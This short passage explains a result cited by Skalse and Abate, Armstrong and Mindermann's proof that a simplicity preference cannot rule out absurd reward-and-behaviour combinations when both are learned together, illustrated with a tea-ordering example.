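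Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, when the reward and the model of behaviour are learned together, a preference for simple combinations never rules out all the absurd ones. For example, "she wants tea and does what gets her what she wants" is hardly shorter than "she hates tea and does the opposite of what she wants", and both predict that she will order tea.
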